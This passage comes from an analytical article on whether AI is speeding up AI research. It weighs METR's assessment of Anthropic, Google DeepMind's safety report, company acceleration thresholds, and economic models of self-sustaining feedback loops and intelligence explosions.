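| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 10.9 times | 46% |
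| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The credits surely understate AI's role, because many reports omit how the flaw was found. But more discoveries don't necessarily mean that each one has become much easier, because companies have also spent far more on searching. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million of Mythos Preview usage for this work. The additional flaws are somewhat less serious on average. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45 per cent from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10 per cent, though attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

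METR finds that mathematics is likely accelerating, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure the papers' value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to value, but they are too short to give a growth rate. For example, Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 solutions with known dates between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Mathematicians and AI systems fully or partly solved three more in roughly the next eight months. At the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in eight months.

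With help from Claude Fable, a mathematician also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed, and the result settled one of the eighteen problems Stephen Smale listed in 1998. METR still considers the evidence from such lists weak. It is also unclear how far progress in mathematics carries over to AI research, where ideas can't be proved and have to work in expensive experiments.

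Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in them. Its seven algorithm series include solvers for planning problems, the chess program Stockfish and contests to train small neural networks as fast as possible. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and METR attributes none of that to AI. In a contest to train a GPT-2-style language model quickly, AI was credited with five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. Contestants have set records more regularly since September 2025, perhaps because some used AI without saying so.

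METR calls this result a puzzle because AI seems to do such work well when someone tries it. In January 2026, one group reported new records on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. METR suggests that people may have spent much less on AI in this area than in security, the problems may be harder for AI, the data may be poorer, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

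Secrecy is a serious possibility in AI research, because a method that makes training cheaper is worth more to a company if its rivals don't know about it. Anthropic has limited how much Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier model development. Some of the series are also updated too rarely to be informative. The solver company Gurobi, for example, publishes one speed comparison a year, and its latest is from 2025. These records are therefore poor evidence about what happens inside the leading companies, but they are better evidence against the broader claim that access to a strong model is enough to speed up work on algorithms everywhere.

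### The thresholds that companies have set

Anthropic and OpenAI have each said how much acceleration would worry them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, defines "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average rate between 2018 and 2024, within a single year. The policy's 2025 version measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year on average, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

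OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

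Public data would quickly show OpenAI's fivefold pace. In the detection example, the index would climb 75 points a year instead of 15, and the difference would be 4.7 standard errors after three models, or four months. Anthropic's doubling would take about six models to confirm, and by then the faster progress would have lasted ten months. The "High" level might never appear in a trend, because it describes how much help researchers get, and a shortage of chips could keep that help from speeding up model progress.

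Anthropic's choice of baseline is also a problem, because a company that compares its progress with the years before reasoning models could report a doubling even if AI's own work contributed very little. On Epoch's index, progress was already 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before, although AI agents contributed almost nothing at the time. The index doesn't measure effective compute, so this doesn't mean that the industry nearly crossed Anthropic's threshold.

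## Investigations inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Public trends don't include the models that companies keep to themselves, and they rarely show why a company's models improve. Two reports from autumn 2026 drew on internal records. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind.

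### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two researchers who, METR believes, know most about measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research.

Anthropic gave METR far more data than it has published. Zvi quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, a history of the efficiency of the company's training methods, and the computing power used for each kind of training. METR also saw headcounts, records of which employees were responsible for which advances, spending on AI agents, staff surveys by team, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR could look directly at whether training methods were improving faster, whereas Kwa had to infer the speed of research from a single published figure for code. Anthropic withheld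 a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It still depends on a company's goodwill for this kind of access. In return for access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

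METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The investigators don't seem to have set out to find this result. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### A doubled pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two indexes use the same statistical method on different tests. *Epoch AI*, an online overview of that organisation's work, describes the AECI as drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

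Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the AECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's slightly different overall judgement is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it allows for doubts about the index as well as for chance. Only "most" of the METR staff on the project share this judgement, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the opening of METR's report.

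The doubling applies to test scores. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that it doesn't mean each team finishes its work in half the time or that new Claude models will come out twice as often. He also notes that the estimate varies beyond the confidence interval when METR changes its method.

METR says its estimate might be too high for two reasons. The AECI focuses on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the progress of Anthropic's models may have sped up less on other tasks. A company may also train its models with its own benchmarks in mind.

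Another reason is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Public scores give this some support. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5 in July, Claude models gained 11.6 points while Epoch's trend line gained 9.4. If the comparison ends with Fable 5 in June, they gained 12.5 points against 7.7. Claude was improving 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the field, which is consistent with Anthropic catching up but also with its research having sped up.

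The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### What the unreleased models added

In August, Anthropic's second risk report had already rated the danger from automated research "low", though with less confidence than before because the models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

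System cards, which describe how a company tested a new model, gave more precise figures. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 times.

The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not establish that Anthropic was getting faster by the month. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, and METR said its figure was higher than Haiku's because it had included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October.

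A few new models can change the estimate this much because scores at the end of the period strongly affect the slope of the line. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year, and then six released models, two months apart, lie exactly on a line that rises by 25.5 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If three unreleased models from the last few months each score about 3 points above that line, the best-fitting line through all nine rises by 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the old pace. That 3-point gap is no bigger than the typical chance error in the earlier detection example.

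A fair comparison also has to date released and unreleased models in the same way, because a company finishes training a model some time before releasing it. If the wait is usually two months, dating released models by their launch and unreleased ones by the end of their training would make the unreleased models appear about 4 points ahead of the line, even with no change in pace.

Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. Zvi agrees that the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The new models make that reading harder to believe, because the scores kept climbing after the jump. But Wildeford overstates the point, since the Haiku card already gave 1.7 without the newest models, while Epoch's public index showed no new acceleration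 in the field as a whole. The result therefore depends at least as much on the choice of index, and on comparing Claude only with earlier Claude models, as on including the internal models.

### The case for crediting AI

METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of today's acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would be adding 80 per cent of the old pace, and without AI the company would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the same share means that AI adds just 24 per cent of the old pace.

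METR's argument works partly by elimination. METR started from the view that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress has relied on growing computing power. Going faster would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. METR then established with confidence that training compute had not begun to grow faster. That leaves an unusual increase in something else, and AI use is an obvious candidate.

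This partly answers the sceptics Ball mentioned, who pointed to Anthropic's growing spending on computing power. If training compute triples every year both before and after October 2025, it contributes equally to the pace of progress in both periods, so it can be the largest single cause of progress without causing the acceleration.

However, METR's conclusion about compute covers only training. Research effort also includes experimental compute, and a company that suddenly gave its researchers many more chips for trial runs could speed up without any help from AI. The 20 per cent that METR assigns to other causes leaves some room for this.

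The direct evidence for AI's role comes from staff. METR found that interviews and surveys of staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace of research, although it gave little weight to the twelvefold gains reported in informal polls. Staff also said that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as believing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

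"Consistent with" is a fairly weak claim, because people who feel several times more productive would probably give similar interviews whether AI had sped the company up by 30 per cent or by 100 per cent. Thomas adds that methods, data and the organisation of research can all change alongside AI use, so the cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself.

The timing also makes it hard to credit AI with most of the faster trend, which began in October 2025, when AI's help was still small. If the pace had already doubled by February 2026, when Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, AI explained at most a fifth of the increase. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

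For AI to explain four fifths of the same increase by October 2026, its contribution must have grown about fourfold while the other causes shrank to a quarter of their earlier size. This could have happened if, for example, a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning was running out just as agents became useful. Alternatively, the pace may have been well below double at first and well above it later, a change hidden by fitting one straight line to the whole year. METR saw signs of further recent increases, which fit this second explanation. The second explanation would also be better evidence of a strengthening loop, which should keep bending the trend upward. A year of scores is too short to tell which explanation is right.

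Even if the 80 per cent figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure the strength of the loop. Anthropic gets more help from AI than it did a year ago because its models are better and because it runs far more copies of them. The better models are part of the core feedback loop. But Anthropic pays for the chips that run the extra copies with revenue and investors' money, which are outside inputs under Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

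If Anthropic had kept its 2025 models and bought enough chips to run ten times as many agents, its research would probably have sped up. An investigator would be right to attribute that speedup to AI, but it would not have come from any improvement in AI.

### No bottleneck in sight

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would be a significant bottleneck preventing further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of several bottlenecks changed repeatedly as Anthropic supplied more detailed information.

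The finding does not fully support the conclusion. A company in a damped loop can progress at twice its old pace for years without speeding up further. To expect more acceleration, one needs to know that additional AI help will be as useful as it has been so far. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, which is more relevant here.

But we would also expect a year of good returns during one of Cunningham and Shetty's growth spurts. METR could check which methods had improved, and by how much, for signs of a coming slowdown, but readers can't because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

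### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish gave a longer defence on the day of publication, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give competitors "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the costs and benefits.

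The argument is reasonable for details such as a new training method, but less convincing for aggregate figures. Anthropic could presumably publish the growth rate of its experimental compute, or a range for it, without teaching anyone how to train a model.

The redactions also affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Outsiders know what the 1.9 measures and how uncertain it is, and they can compare it with public scores. The claim that AI caused most of the increase depends much more on the hidden material, because Anthropic concealed what drives the speed-up.

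Zvi reads METR as implying that it published only the part of its case it was allowed to, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true of the overall conclusion, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Seeing all the evidence might therefore also give a reader more doubts. METR says that its report fails to make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Zvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

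McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one year.

Whether she is right depends on the baseline. The policy's baseline runs from 2018 to 2024, while the one METR used for its overall judgement starts in March 2024. If Anthropic's progress had already picked up by then, as the industry's did with reasoning models, a doubling since 2025 would put it well past the threshold. If Anthropic was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, it may be closer to the threshold. A proper comparison also requires converting AECI scores into effective compute, the unit that the policy's 2025 version used.

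### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at a round table on Gemini 4 Argon that the company was moving toward recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. The safety report that Google released at about the same time rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts the two. It also quotes Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind and thinks the "flywheel" speeds up when the team that fine-tunes models asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips.

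According to the report, AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code, and a person checks every change before release. Engineers delegated only 7.5 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9 per cent in September. People are still needed to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Argon solves only about half of the tasks in one of the company's internal tests.

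The 88 per cent figure is a poor measure of speed. If fully delegated changes used to take as long as other changes and now take engineers no time, Google's engineers would work only about 1.14 times as fast. But agents also help with the other 88 per cent of changes, and that help could save much more time. METR found that Anthropic gains mainly from AI that assists people. The figure does show that Google is far from full autonomy, but METR never claimed that Anthropic had reached it.

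Google's internal capability index, which combines 92 tests, is better evidence about the pace. It rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference is not statistically significant, so Google treats the trend as unchanged.

A difference can fail to reach significance because it isn't real or because there is too little data to detect it. In the earlier detection example, the old trend was 15 points a year, and four models spread over six months would give a standard error of about 8 points a year. A doubled trend would be 1.9 standard errors above the old one, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. If Google's index is similarly noisy and covers a similar number of models, the company could have doubled its pace and still found no significant difference.

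Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributes to greater investment and more computing power. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind calling Gemini 4 the company's largest and most ambitious pre-training run so far, which fits that explanation. In the same interview, a month before the safety report, Kilpatrick said that a feedback loop was already visible at Google and that its rivals were seeing it too. He pointed to new versions of Gemini arriving every few weeks.

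Google also surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists. METR had criticized Anthropic's survey of 16 people for its small sample, and the same criticism applies here. Senior staff can see the whole project, but they may spend less time working with agents than the people they manage.

### Kavukcuoglu's different emphasis

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different account in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he attributed both the faster development of Gemini and its better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) also reports that he credited recursive self-improvement with the recent leap in capabilities. By then Google had released four versions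 of Gemini 4, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

He seems to use the term in its weak sense, for AI that helps people develop later AI, and he said that human oversight would remain essential. Read that way, his statement is consistent with the safety report, which also describes AI doing a growing share of the work. But the report attributes Argon's high score to money and chips, while Kavukcuoglu gives AI's help a large part of the credit for Google's progress.

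The pace may have changed in the six or seven weeks between them, since Google released newer models and its staff had more time to use Argon. But that is too little time to establish a change, and four releases in two months don't show one either. The models serve different purposes, so a company can release them more often without improving its best model any faster.

The two statements also had different purposes. A company whose safety report shows substantial acceleration may have to add safeguards, while the head of a laboratory explaining how it caught up with its rivals has a reason to make its methods sound powerful. The safety report is better evidence because it includes measurements, though they only run to September.

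### Whether the companies really differ

The headlines of the two reports conflict more than their numbers do.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR, with Anthropic's data | Google |
| Start of the recent period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Index | AECI, with hundreds of mostly internal tests | Internal index of 92 tests |
| Recent pace compared with before | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3 times, not significant |
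| Code written by AI, September 2026 | More than 90 per cent of contributions | More than 75 per cent of production code |
| Main explanation offered | Use of AI | Investment and compute, for Argon's score |

Google's central figure of 1.3 is at the bottom of the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. With so little data, Google's true figure could be higher, or its research might not have accelerated. The reports therefore don't establish that the two companies are progressing differently, although the evidence for acceleration is much stronger at Anthropic.

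The choice of measure could explain part of the gap. Each company built its index from its own selection of tests, and an index with more programming tasks will rise faster when coding agents improve. The baselines also differ. Google compares the months since April with a period when AI may already have been helping somewhat, which would make any later acceleration look smaller. METR compares a whole year with a time when AI helped only slightly.

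Google may also be behind Anthropic in its use of AI. Its share of AI-written code in September was close to Anthropic's share of merged code in May, though the companies may count differently. In April, Anthropic said that AI had increased its pace by well under a factor of two. If Google is following the same path a few months later, its report describes roughly what Anthropic would have found in the spring.

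There may also be a real difference between the companies. Anthropic's researchers may have better agents or depend on them more. Google, which designs its own chips and has much more money, can speed up its progress by enlarging its training runs, and the report says that is how Argon got ahead of the trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation in Anthropic's case. Two companies could both rise above their old trends in the same year, one mostly by spending more and the other mostly by using AI, and their test scores would look much the same.

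## Estimates of how strong the loop is

Neither report gives a loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate one in September 2026, two months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. They concluded that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but they are very unsure of their inputs, and a plausible change to a single input can reverse the conclusion.

### The threshold of 15 per cent

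The loop gain has three factors: the return to research, the response of capabilities to efficiency, and the response of research effort to capabilities. Almost no evidence exists on the third, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated the first two and calculated how large the third would have to be.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used an estimate that the compute needed for pretraining, the main training run on text, falls to a third every year, which means efficiency triples. They noted that staff numbers at frontier companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and assumed that total research effort also triples every year. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

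They estimated the response of capabilities by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the compute used to train them. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, or a response of 6.5 in their units. They assume that a method that doubles efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or growth slows. Doubling efficiency makes models only 4.5 points better, so the loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point. By their count, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

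### Where the 9 per cent comes from

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. At that time nobody had shown convincingly that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

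ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

Most of the obvious corrections lower this number. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think fourfold is very likely too high. The staff's fourfold estimate was also for Mythos Preview, which scores about 161 on the public index by Naam's conversion, three points more than Opus 4.8. The same uplift over 19 points instead of 16 gives a gain of 0.47.

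A larger problem is that the survey measured people's work, while research effort also includes experimental compute. If labour and compute matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles research effort, which halves the gain to 0.28. Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift would reduce the gain further, to about 0.1, making the loop close to negligible.

On the other hand, the calculation averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the next eight, each point raised uplift by 5 per cent at first and 12 per cent later, and the loop gain rose from 0.33 to 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an increase, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

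However, Anthropic's later polls don't clearly show it. The internal model behind the twelvefold answers might score about 170 on the public index, though that is only a guess. If so, uplift rose from 1 to 12 over about 28 points, which is again about 9 per cent per point.

The paper also describes a method based on spending rather than people's impressions. If a company allocates its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI systems shows how much it gains from slightly more AI labour. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If running AI takes 10 per cent of research spending, one point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, which gives a loop gain of only 0.1 to 0.2. Even using the 30 per cent estimate, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold.

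No company publishes this share, and the estimates of what each percentage point is worth rely on work from 2023. But the method gives a reason to expect the gain to rise, because companies are rapidly moving research compute to AI agents.

A constant gain of 0.56 is also hard to reconcile with what METR found in November. Such a loop would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, but it would take years to get there, like the damped loop in the earlier example. If AI caused most of a doubling within a year, then either the gain must have been higher recently or Anthropic got much of the extra help by paying for more chips to run agents.

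### How fast algorithms improve

The estimated return to research depends heavily on which rate of algorithmic progress is used. Besides the threefold estimate for pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates about sixfold a year. If research effort still triples every year and everything else stays the same, the calibration changes as follows.

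| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Loop gain | Growth in training compute that fits the ECI trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 3.6-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 3.1-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 | 1.8-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 1.1-fold |

If efficiency grew tenfold, the 9 per cent response is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the estimates of efficiency and effort must cover the same period, and effort probably grew more than threefold once companies began to run large numbers of agents. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency grew tenfold, the loop gain would be about 0.8, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

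The last column is a rough check on these rates. Since April 2024, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen by 15.5 points a year. Under this calibration, that requires effective compute to grow elevenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, training compute must have barely grown.

That once seemed unlikely, because estimates put the growth of training compute at four- to fivefold a year. In December 2026, however, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Overestimating the growth of compute leads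 to underestimating algorithmic progress, so his statement favours the lower rows of the table. It doesn't settle which row is right, because he gave an upper limit for most models and not a growth rate.

Kaplan also published measurements of pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the loss was almost identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. If a point represents about the same improvement on both indexes, those ten points equal a 4.7-fold increase in effective compute. A threefold estimate that covers only pretraining would miss nearly all of that increase. But some of the gain came from using more compute for reinforcement learning, not from better methods.

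Another finding lowers the estimate, which was calibrated on the assumption that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for frontier models. Over five years, that adds up to an eightfold gain for small models and almost a hundredfold gain for frontier models. Some of the gains that seem to come from researchers' work were therefore available only because companies kept buying bigger training runs.

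A self-sustaining loop would have to continue without that growth in compute. The loop gain is 0.47 if the return is based on 2.5-fold progress, and 0.21 if it is based on 1.5-fold progress. Neither figure includes the gains from reinforcement learning, for which nobody has published comparable estimates.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to a self-reinforcing loop than Cunningham and colleagues did. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which means the return on that effort is above one. That would be enough for an explosion once AI does all the research, because doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice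 as many AI researchers. But Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers, who were also getting more chips for their experiments every year. Researchers in a loop that runs on software alone would not get more chips.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experimental compute. A researcher with few chips might think harder and run only the most promising trials, or might have no way of knowing which ideas work without testing them all. If labour and compute start out equally important, the effect of a tenfold increase in labour with the same compute depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between them.

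| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with tenfold labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The companies should have shifted their spending towards compute if they could easily substitute it for labour, but kept buying the two in the same proportions if they needed a fixed mix.

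In the main specification, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. This means that when labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company uses about 28 per cent more compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

The alternative specification allows for the growing size of frontier models. A company that trains bigger models needs bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments each company could afford instead of its raw compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing without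 additional experiments, and an explosion could happen only if old discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused one by themselves.

The data can't show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's research and development that year used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

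A wrong ratio would do little harm if it stayed constant, but in the frontier specification a constant ratio means that no company ever changed how many experiments it could run, because the number of experiments is experimental compute divided by training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their main result is also sensitive to the, price calculation and the data used. The elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute in another way, and it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used data from 2020 onwards. Both of these lower estimates are compatible with an elasticity of one, the boundary between substitutes and complements.

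The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers waste less compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, someone who can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the same compute. They treat this skill as fixed, but AI might improve it. Opus 5.5's efficiency on TasteVal suggests it can, but experiments on a single chip can't show which methods work differently at scale, and those may be the methods that matter most to a frontier company.

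Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with his claim that algorithms have driven progress, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. METR saw no sign that experimental compute would hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months, but Anthropic's supply of chips is also growing.

### When money can buy more compute

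The 15 per cent threshold leaves out the investment loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition for explosive growth that covers both this loop and the technological one. They list everything that accumulates, such as better algorithms, chips and data, and record how much a 1 per cent increase in each speeds up the accumulation of every other. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above one. For this to happen, the two loops together have to overcome diminishing returns.

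In a simple simulation where AI fully automates software research and does just 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. Neither Anthropic nor Google has achieved full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to a sum of three gains:

research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

They don't quantify it, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year while the ECI record rose by 15.5 points, or 7 per cent more revenue per point. If better models caused all of that growth and compute rose in step with revenue, the training channel would contribute 0.07 × 6.5 ≈ 0.46. Two thirds of research spending goes on compute, so the research channel would add about 0.3. The total would exceed one even if the research loop contributed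 only 0.28.

The estimate that the two economic channels add 0.77 is probably too high, because some revenue growth comes from customers discovering models that already exist. If better models caused only a third of the growth, the two channels would add about 0.25.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself after AI research is automated. The figure is 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. The two chip loops are slower but have higher odds. All three figures are judgements rather than measurements.

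### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's findings to work backward from the observed pace, and concluded that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Since AI speeds up the search for better algorithms but not the growth of training compute, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in that search, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra therefore estimates an increase of about tenfold, close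 to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

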